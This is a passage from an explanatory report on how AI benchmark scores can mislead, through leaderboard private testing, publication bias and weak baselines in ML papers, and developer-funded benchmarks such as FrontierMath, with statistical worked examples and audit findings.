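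It also said, correctly, that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping error margins, but noise of that size is enough to produce the winner's curse.

On fairness, LMArena said that a policy it published in March 2024 let any developer enter as many versions as LMArena's systems could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised that a future policy would explicitly state that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the rule had not been obvious to everyone.

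LMArena objected that the training experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues answer in the paper that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the site's human rankings. However, that correlation describes ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on the site's own prompts. The experiment shows that such training can help, but 200 points is a poor estimate of the gain with human voters.

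LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. The study's figure was 8.8%, but it left out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often in contests to give users a better experience. This explains why large companies received more data, but it doesn't reduce their advantage.

### The Llama 4 version that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labeled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the version they could download. The public version gave plainer answers, without the chatty style and emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 contests, in which the experimental model's answers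 were longer and more engaging.

In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena added the public version to the site and promised to update its policies. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the published scores came from a combination of models that no user could get.

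Luck probably had little to do with the experimental model's rank. Voters seem to have liked it, and more votes would have confirmed that. The score misled people because they thought it belonged to a different model.

### Luck, tuning and training

A high rating can come from a lucky measurement, from a version tuned to voters' tastes, or from training on the leaderboard's data. A developer that enters many versions may benefit from all three, but they respond differently to further testing:

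| Source of the gain | After many new votes | On other benchmarks | Evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky measurement | Disappears | No gain | About 13 points for the best of 27 equal versions at 3,000 votes each |
| Version tuned to voters | Remains | Depends on the skill tested | 38 points between two versions of Aya-Vision-32B |
| Training on the site's data | Remains while prompts stay similar | None on MMLU in the one experiment | About 200 points on ArenaHard, with an AI judge |

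Whether the last two are faults depends on what a reader uses the rating for. LMArena says it is good when private testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair view for someone choosing a chatbot, but a gain that came from friendlier answers would mislead someone using the rating to judge how fast AI is becoming more capable.

### The rules since then

One of LMArena's reforms addressed scores inflated by luck. LMArena (2025) announced in its September policy that a model tested anonymously before release would carry a "preliminary" label until it had enough new votes. The site's original promise covered only cases where a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, but it specified 2,000 new votes, and the policy gives no number. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and the site adds 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original inflation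 remains, whereas counting only the new votes would remove it.

In July 2025, the site had already begun to give less weight to the kinds of contests that occur most often, so that heavily sampled models would not dominate the ratings. This widened the error margins and produced more ties. The site now also keeps a public list of retired models.

Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a model onto the leaderboard up to two weeks before its public release, but only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

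Singh and colleagues asked Arena to cap the number of private versions and permanently publish every score. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Developers can still enter several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version, without disclosing how many they tried. Private models may take part in up to 80% of contests, and Arena still shares conversations from those tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

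## State-of-the-art chasing and publication bias in research papers

A paper that proposes a new method usually tests it on a standard benchmark, and it has a better chance of acceptance if the method beats the best published score. Critics call the pursuit of these records state-of-the-art chasing. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers commonly object when a method lacks a result on some well-known dataset or falls short of the record there. Authors who expect that objection have a reason to leave failures unpublished, tune their own method more than competing ones, and report their luckiest run.

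### Three ways to show a gain that isn't there

Suppose that the best published score on a benchmark is 80% and that 100 research groups each try a new idea at the same time. None of the ideas helps, so every method has a true score of 80%, but luck in training and in the choice of test questions gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 1 point. If journals accept only scores of 81% or more, about 16 groups will publish, and their papers will report an average gain of 1.5 points. Each of those groups measured honestly, and readers would need the 84 unpublished results to see that the gains were luck.

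The same filter can hide progress. The highest of the 100 scores becomes the record, and it will be about 82.5% on average. A later method with a true score of 81%, which is a real improvement, has only about a 7% chance of beating it.

Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an equally good old one. Most methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers choose by trial and error. Suppose that both methods' scores vary with the settings around an average of 75%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 50 combinations of settings for the new method and two for the old one, the best new score will average 79.5% and the best old one 76.1%. The new method would score about 79.5% again with the same settings, so the 3.4-point gap isn't luck, but the old method would have caught up on average with another 48 tries.

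Authors can also choose among runs of a single method. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. If a method averages 80% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, authors who try ten seeds and publish only the best result will report about 80.8%. This is the same winner's curse that comes from selecting among model versions.

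Different checks expose these three problems:

| Source of the false gain | Gain in the example | After retraining and testing on new data | After tuning the old method equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures left unpublished | 1.5 points | Disappears | Remains |
| Unequal tuning | 3.4 points | Remains | Disappears |
| Best seed reported | 0.8 points | Disappears | Remains |

### Old methods that nobody had tuned

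Between 2019 and 2024, researchers reran published work in several specialized fields and repeatedly found that new methods had been compared with poorly tuned baselines. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed deep learning methods for recommender systems. Where code or data was missing, the team wrote to the papers' authors and waited 30 days. They were able to reproduce seven of the 18.

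They then tried 35 combinations of settings for each of several simple methods, such as one that recommends whatever similar users liked. For six of the seven papers, the simple methods often beat the new one. The exception, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the simple methods, but a linear model from 2011 came close to it once they tuned that model too. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods they were able to reproduce.

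In another case, the cause was how the data had been divided for training and testing. A method called SpectralCF beat the best simple method by 50% on a set of film ratings when the auditors used the division its developers had shared. The test portion contained far more popular films than a random division would produce. On new random divisions, SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations captured 18.4% of the films they should have included, compared with 18.5% for recommending the most popular films to everyone and 28.8% for a simple method based on similar users. The auditors asked the developers about the division but received no explanation.

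The audit used the settings reported in the papers for the neural methods and ran a new search only for the simple ones. That seems fair, because the researchers who proposed the neural methods already had every reason to find good settings. But someone who sets out to show that old methods are underrated also has a reason to tune them well.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, avoided this by giving every method the same treatment. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a search for one picture finds others like it. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues ran 50 rounds of automated tuning for each of 14 methods, using only training data, and averaged ten runs with the best settings. The table gives the share of test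 pictures whose nearest neighbor showed the same kind of object, for some of the methods:

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | – | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3% | 84.5% | 76.1% |

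The oldest method scored highest on the bird dataset and trailed the best method by about 3 to 4 points on the other two. Scores therefore improved somewhat over 13 years but did not come close to doubling, which is impossible from 81.8%. The low scores reported for the old methods seem to have come partly from a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. Later papers kept citing its numbers instead of running the old methods.

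Some of the claimed progress came from other changes. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a stronger network than its competitors did. A 2019 paper froze part of the network during training without mentioning it. According to a comment in the paper's code, this added 2 points on the bird dataset. Most papers also used no separate validation data. They checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest, which is another way of picking the best of several noisy results.

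Identical conditions can also put a method at a disadvantage. FastAP, one of the newer methods, did poorly with batches of 32 images and much better with batches of 256. Still, the audit shows how unequal tuning distorts a progress chart. The newest methods' scores may be accurate, but the line is too steep because the early methods' scores are too low.

### Weak baselines and missing losses in fluid dynamics

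A baseline is the existing method that a paper compares its new method against. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional software. Conventional solvers can run faster if the user accepts a less precise answer, so a fair test uses an efficient conventional solver and compares both methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat conventional methods, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules.

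McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver did better in seven. One claimed speed-up of 1,000 times shrank to seven times. Another paper's method, reported as 24 times faster, was ten times slower in the new comparison. They mostly picked highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten shouldn't be read as an estimate for the whole field. But papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines were producing many of the large ones.

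They also checked whether negative results were going unreported. In a random sample of papers on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned an experimental success or failure. Of these, 220 mentioned only successes, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only failures. These counts alone don't prove bias, because the methods might work that well.

In a better test, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than conventional solvers. Only seven gave a speed comparison, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional solvers, 61 made the comparison in the abstract. Some researchers in the slower group may have left the comparison out because they thought the result was already well known, and McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of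 reporting bias, not proof. Either way, someone who counted published speed comparisons would find that almost all were wins.

### How many published improvements could be luck

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much randomness alone changes benchmark scores. They trained models for five tasks (two image, two text and one biology) and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for most sources. The choice of examples for training and testing changed scores the most. The model's random starting values usually caused less than half as much variance. Repeating the automated search for good settings caused about as much variance as the starting values, so papers that report an average over several seeds still miss much of the noise.

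The average published improvement was about twice the standard deviation of a single result. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated researchers who treat a gap of that size as proof that one method is better. With one run of each method, these researchers declared a winner between equally good methods about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements, defined as those where the better method would win at least three-quarters of paired runs.

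These error rates matter more when only apparent improvements are published. Suppose that 20 of 100 new ideas are real improvements. Single runs would detect five of them and would also show apparent gains for eight of the 80 ideas that don't help. Of the 13 resulting papers, eight, or 62%, would report a gain that isn't real. The proportion depends heavily on how many of the ideas are good, which nobody knows.

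When researchers averaged 50 runs while still requiring the same large gap, false alarms fell below 5%, but they missed about 90% of real improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend counting how often the new method beats the old one in paired runs, with a confidence interval around that share. In the simulation, this gave about 5% false alarms and 30% misses. At those rates, if 20 of 100 ideas were good, four of the 18 published gains (22%) would be false.

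### The choice of tasks and the pull of popular datasets

Even a fair comparison can depend on which tasks it includes. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using every possible subset of four tasks. Across these 70 subsets, six different models came first. On a set of 19 image tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average correlation of only 0.60 with their overall ranking, where 1 would mean the same order, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. In a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, leaving out one task changed the winner in two of four cases.

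Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, so small differences could easily reorder them. The result is therefore more relevant to which of several closely matched models is ahead than to how much the whole group improved.

Using the same tasks for everyone prevents authors from picking favorable ones, but it steers a field toward methods that do well on those tasks. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks compare two pieces of text, which suits models that can process both texts together. With other, equally reasonable tasks, researchers might have put more effort into different designs. On a popular benchmark, a new approach also competes with methods that use years of accumulated tricks, so it may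 score lower at first even if it has more potential.

Ott and colleagues found a similar concentration on a few datasets across language processing and computer vision. In recommender systems, by contrast, the papers in the 2019 audit used more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers, and their authors rarely justified the choice. It is hard to know whether progress extends beyond a few popular tests, and hard to tell whether there has been any progress when papers use too many different ones.

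### The ImageNet retest

The audits might suggest that records on a famous benchmark mean very little, especially after thousands of attempts on the same test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this by building new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, using pictures from the original sources and the original labeling instructions. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones.

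All the models lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order hardly changed, and the newer models lost less:

| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, best model on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% |

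The gain on ImageNet was 26.4 points on the original test images and 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that repeated use of the original test was an unlikely explanation for the lower scores on them. When they kept only the easiest new images, scores almost exactly matched the originals.

The argument that newer models lost less depends partly on measuring losses in percentage points, because the score curve flattens near the top. If the old and new versions have the same slope, capability gains on the new images were about 9% smaller for ImageNet and 13% smaller for CIFAR-10. Even if overfitting caused all of that difference, which is doubtful, reusing the test would have inflated progress by only 10% to 14%.

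Contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, gave a similar result. Entrants can check their progress on a public ranking many times, but a separate test that the organizers use only once decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) measured how often a search for good settings ends with a choice that looks better during the search but does worse on new data. This did not happen in about 60% of searches. Neural networks were among the methods more prone to it.

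These results are good evidence that people can reuse a test many times without making its rankings worthless. They are much weaker evidence about whether baselines were well tuned, because a badly tuned old method would score badly on the new images too. They also don't measure how many failures went unpublished. ImageNet may also be a favorable case, because so many groups competed on it that somebody had probably tuned each major design well. In a small field, the only people running an old method may be those trying to replace it.

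### Language models

Few groups can afford to train a large language model even twice, so choosing the best seed is less of a concern for these models than for the small ones in these audits. Copying baseline scores is still common, as the audit of technical reports on open-weight models showed. In metric learning, this spread scores that were much too low. With language models, the copied scores could also be too high, because a score in a rival's announcement is probably the best one the rival could get.

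Papers that propose a better prompt or harness for an existing model are closer to the older cases, because rerunning the baseline is relatively cheap and, as Liu and Han's reruns of coding tasks showed, luck has a large effect on results.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tune old and new methods equally and report how much tuning each received. In metric learning, most of the claimed progress disappeared under equal tuning. Repeating whole experiments takes more computing, but Bouthillier and colleagues reduced the computing needed by searching for good settings once and then varying everything else at random. This took 21 hours of computing for 100 results instead of 1,070, and it was more reliable than the usual practice of changing only the starting values.

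McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to accept registered reports, so that failures get published too. Reviewers of a registered report judge the question and the method before the authors run any experiments. The journal or conference promises to publish the result whatever it is, provided the authors follow their plan. McGreivy and Hakim also argue that a paper should be rejected for ignoring good practice when it compares a method with a baseline, but not for failing to beat the baseline. They admit that most of their reforms would mean more work and more negative results for machine learning researchers.

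Antidepressant trials provide some evidence that registration and reporting rules work, since journal articles exaggerated the drugs' effects less after those rules became stricter. Other changes could have contributed, and drug companies had to follow the rules, whereas registered reports would be optional for most AI researchers.

Contests change researchers' incentives without requiring anyone to publish a failure. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013) points out that skilled researchers who write papers put their effort into tuning methods they invented, while contestants use whatever they think will win, so an old method gets expert tuning if it has a chance. McGreivy and Hakim similarly want funding agencies to pay scientists to set challenge problems, like the long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. They prefer problems that conventional methods cannot solve,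 or can solve only with extreme effort, because such problems have either no baseline or a standard one.

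## Benchmarks built or funded by AI developers

AI developers pay for some of the benchmarks used to rank frontier models and write others themselves. Baack and colleagues studied the 231 benchmarks that major developers highlighted in 2025 and found that 43.9% of the authors worked in industry, 39.0% in universities and 0.4% in government. The gap between industry and universities was wider for benchmarks published in 2025 (49.3% against 33.0%) and for the new benchmarks that American and European developers highlighted (64.5% against 27.9%).

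These are shares of authors, so a benchmark with 50 authors counts ten times as much as one with five. A more direct measure is the number of benchmarks that developers wholly or partly made and then reported their own models on. There are 36 of these, 19 of them from 2025. About 65 of the 231 benchmarks came out in 2025, so these self-made benchmarks account for about 29% of that year's benchmarks and 10% of the older ones. OpenAI alone highlighted ten benchmarks of its own.

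Baack and colleagues read this as a growing trend, and they may be right, but their data cover a single year of announcements. Developers have good reason to feature tests they have just published, and may have stopped reporting the ones they wrote in 2022. Showing that the practice has grown would require counting the self-made tests in the 2022 announcements.

### Writing, paying, seeing and owning

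A developer can influence a test without writing it. It can pay someone else to write it, see the questions in advance, or own a share in the firm that makes it. Any of these can happen without the others, and they open the way to different distortions:

| What the developer does | What this could distort | How |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | Topic and difficulty | It can choose tasks and grading rules that suit its own models |
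| Pays for the test | Topic and timing | It decides which subjects get a test, and its contract may control what the public hears and when |
| Sees the questions in advance | Access | It can train on them, or use them to choose between versions of a model |
| Owns a share in the maker | Timing and publication | The maker may hesitate to publish results that embarrass its shareholder |

An AI developer can own part of a company that builds benchmarks. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in June 2025. Scale AI had already helped organize Humanity's Last Exam, and it released SWE-Bench Pro three months later. The stake has given Meta no obvious advantage, since Anthropic's models held the top scores on SWE-Bench Pro by mid-2026, but readers who know about the stake can check for one.

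Seeing the questions can raise a score even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on 237 questions and launches the one that does best. If each version's true score is 50%, each result has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The best of ten results overstates the true score by up to 1.54 standard errors on average (the winner's curse), so the launched model would look up to 5 points better than it is. Its expected score on questions the developer had never seen would still be 50%.

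### The FrontierMath agreement

Under a single contract, an AI developer funded FrontierMath, owned its questions and had early access to them. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, with original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It kept nearly all the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or enter them into online tools such as Overleaf. Most outsiders, and many contributors, assumed that no AI company would see the questions except when Epoch AI tested its models.

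On December 20, OpenAI announced o3 and said that the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, where every other model was below 2%. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

In January 2025, a contractor who posts as Meemi drew attention to the funding in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and complained that many of the people who wrote problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the lack of openness was a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that the two organizations had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training".

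A few days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. (Nat Friedman, an investor, had paid for a pilot before OpenAI became involved.)

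Epoch AI also needed permission to announce OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. Besiroglu had said that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money. According to the later statement, nothing had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true, because Epoch AI could have mentioned the sponsor without naming OpenAI. It had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was paying.

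Besiroglu wrote as if the held-out set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that his team was still developing it. Glazer personally believed OpenAI's 25% score, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even this test would not be enough, because OpenAI would own the text of the held-out problems too.

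One commenter under Meemi's post thought that some contributors had probably hoped to help build a warning sign for dangerous capabilities, but that access to such a hard test would help OpenAI build stronger models faster. If Epoch AI runs the test on a finished model, the developer learns one score, but a developer that holds the questions can measure the results of hundreds of small experiments. Others in the discussion doubted that the effect was large, or thought that the benefit of informing the public about AI progress outweighed it. The critics' account of how repeated testing helps a developer seems sound, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used FrontierMath this way. The company said that it had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

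The secrecy around the deal misled readers of the o3 announcement, who had no way to know that the company announcing the record owned the test, or that it had run the test itself. Branford and Kraft go further and argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That is too strong, because Epoch AI could still run the test on anyone's models.

### Whether access raised OpenAI's scores

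In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. The 25% had come from a version that used more computing power. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% and that o3-mini also beat o3. The 15-point gap embarrassed OpenAI, but the low score is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that o3 had memorized the answers to most of the test. A model that had done so would have scored far more than 10%.

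Held-out problems give a better check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes OpenAI's access to the benchmark in 2026. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions, and hadn't seen the other 20 problems or their solutions. Only Tier 4 therefore answers Romer's objection.

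The table also includes results for two earlier models, taken from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro's figures count any problem it solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
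| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If access had helped much, scores in the third column should be higher than those in the fourth. That is true only in Tiers 1–3, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. With only 53 held-out problems, the standard error of that gap is about 7.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, the test would usually miss the 5-point gain in the worked example, though it can rule out a very large effect of access, such as 30 points.

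In Tier 4, all three models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI says that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large about 3% of the time, according to an exact test. OpenAI's access to the other problems can't explain a gap in this direction. The held-out problems are probably easier for models, which weakens the whole comparison because an easier held-out set could also hide a benefit from access.

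Testing a model from another developer would help settle this. If Claude also scored much higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems, the gap would come from the problems themselves. Any advantage from access would then show up as a difference between Claude's gap and GPT's.

Even if access caused the whole 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3, the effect on a progress chart would be small. GPT-5.4 Pro's score there should then have been 42% instead of 50%, a difference of less than two months of frontier progress on a curve with a slope of 4.

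### The 2026 correction and saturation

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after human review, and the new version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. That left 338 problems, 12 of them public.

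The correction raised scores without any change in the models. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty. If models could not get credit for those, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three-fifths of that maximum. A chart that joins old and new scores would make part of this increase look like progress by the models.

The errors might also have offered a way to detect memorization. A model that had memorized the answer key would repeat its mistakes, while one that worked out the problems would give different answers. If OpenAI's models had not memorized the key, they should not have matched its wrong answers more often than other companies' models did. Only Epoch AI and OpenAI have the data for that comparison.

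Anthropic took the lead on the corrected version of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%, both in Epoch AI's own harness at maximum reasoning effort. Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored below 10% at the start of the year. The tier has 41 private problems, so the lead is about five problems and could be due to luck. But Anthropic had no access to the test and still overtook OpenAI, which owned it, so access was not necessary for a high score.

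By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". Tier 4 is so small that this score means missing one problem. About a year earlier, GPT-5 Pro had set the Tier 4 record at 13%.

### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI wrote HealthBench with help from 262 physicians and published it in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and the physicians wrote the criteria for a good reply to each. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at launch, 60%, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the replies.

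Such a lead is hard to interpret. A company that cares about medical advice is likely both to train its models to give it and to write a test of it, so its model may lead because it is better. It may also lead because the company's idea of a good answer shaped the training, the criteria and the grader. Grading by doctors or by another company's model would help separate these explanations, but more questions from the same source would not.

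By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat OpenAI's own GPT-5 and the other models OpenAI tested on GDPval, a set of tasks from paid occupations that OpenAI released in September 2025. Two launches are too few to show how often a developer's own model wins, but they do show that building the benchmark doesn't guarantee first place, at least when people outside the company judge the results, as experts in each occupation did for GDPval.

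### The case for letting developers do it

Epoch AI approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before settling on OpenAI, and it says that tests of this quality need substantial resources. One reader of Meemi's post estimated the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, based on job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. Neither organization confirmed the figure, but it is plausible, since the prizes alone for Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000. A university group would struggle to raise that much for a test that might be obsolete in two years.

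Developers also know where models fail, because they see the failures first. OpenAI wrote GSM8K to diagnose its own models, and it gave Epoch AI technical advice as well as money. It also paid for engineers to check hundreds of SWE-bench tasks, which no outside group had done on that scale. But these contributions also reflect a developer's view of what matters. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 already tested mathematics at least in part, and OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath went to the same subject.

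Developers have published results unfavorable to them. OpenAI did so with GDPval and again in its launch table for Astra, which included the model's loss on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath contract also left Epoch AI free to publish o3's 10% and Fable 5's lead, although a sponsor that wanted to control the results could have asked for a veto. But nobody outside the companies can count any unfavorable results that stayed private.

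### Who else pays, and the rules on conflicts

Philanthropy is the main alternative to funding from AI developers. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding From OpenAI* described Epoch AI in January 2025 as a nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. Epoch AI now says that the same grants and donations that fund the rest of its work pay for most of its benchmarking, along with dedicated grants and commissions for particular projects. It still accepts commercial work, and its *Work with our experts* page offers benchmark development to clients, with FrontierMath as an example. An organization can therefore be independent in most of its work and still have a customer among the companies it ranks.

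After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly for each benchmark. It has largely done so for FrontierMath. Its results page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch AI's posts on new records have also given the number of held-out problems. Our World in Data repeats the disclosure beside its own FrontierMath chart.

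But the promise covers only disclosure, so Epoch AI is still free to sell exclusive access again. In the January 2025 discussion, one of its staff guessed that a planned benchmark on computer use would stay private and under Epoch AI's control "to the extent this is feasible for us", but declined to commit to that publicly. Other participants wanted OpenAI to put in writing its promise not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that this would be very reassuring and asked how anyone would check that the company had kept the promise. Even so, a whistleblower could have cited a written promise.

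Academic papers have conventions for declaring conflicts of interest. Baack and colleagues, for example, disclose that one of them used to work for Google DeepMind, whose announcements they studied. But developers now announce record benchmark scores mostly in blog posts and press releases, where no editor asks for such a statement. Independent evaluators can also depend on developers without taking their money, as METR did when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results on GPT-5.6 Sol.

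A benchmark can avoid the problem of access by using unsolved problems, since a sponsor can't obtain solutions that don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer collection of such problems, which mathematicians proposed and an editorial board reviewed. Each has resisted serious attempts to solve it, and software can check a proposed solution. However, such a test may not distinguish between models for a long time. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch AI tested it.

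## Evidence from measures not designed around what models fail

Most people who built the benchmarks described so far knew what current models could do, and that knowledge may have shaped the trends. A measure whose difficulty was set for another purpose, such as ranking students, can serve as a control. If scores on it rise too, the habit of building tests slightly too hard for current models can't explain that rise.

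The choice of benchmarks can bias a capability index, and a control has biases of its own. If the two give about the same yearly rate, their biases are about equal. Both biases may be small, or they may share a cause, such as developers deciding which results to publish on both measures. If the rates differ, the comparison alone can't show which is wrong.

### Contests written for students

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students three hours for 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing earns almost nothing. The organizers write new questions each year to rank students. OpenAI's own announcements give these scores:

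| Model and announcement | Contest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as tested for the o1 launch (September 2024) | AIME 2024 | 12% |
| o1, one answer per question (September 2024) | AIME 2024 | 74% |
| o1, vote over 64 answers (September 2024) | AIME 2024 | 83% |
| o3 preview (December 2024) | AIME 2024 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | AIME 2025 | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | AIME 2025 | 100% |

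OpenAI's best score rose from 12% to 97% in the seven months after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. A test can therefore saturate quickly even if nobody designed it around AI.

However, AIME is a poor guide to the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that o3 is 0.74 units of capability ahead of GPT-4o. That gap would explain the rise in AIME scores only if the contest had a steep slope of about 7. Either its questions are similar in difficulty, or models improved faster at contest mathematics than at other things. The second explanation is plausible because developers trained the first reasoning models heavily on problems of this kind.

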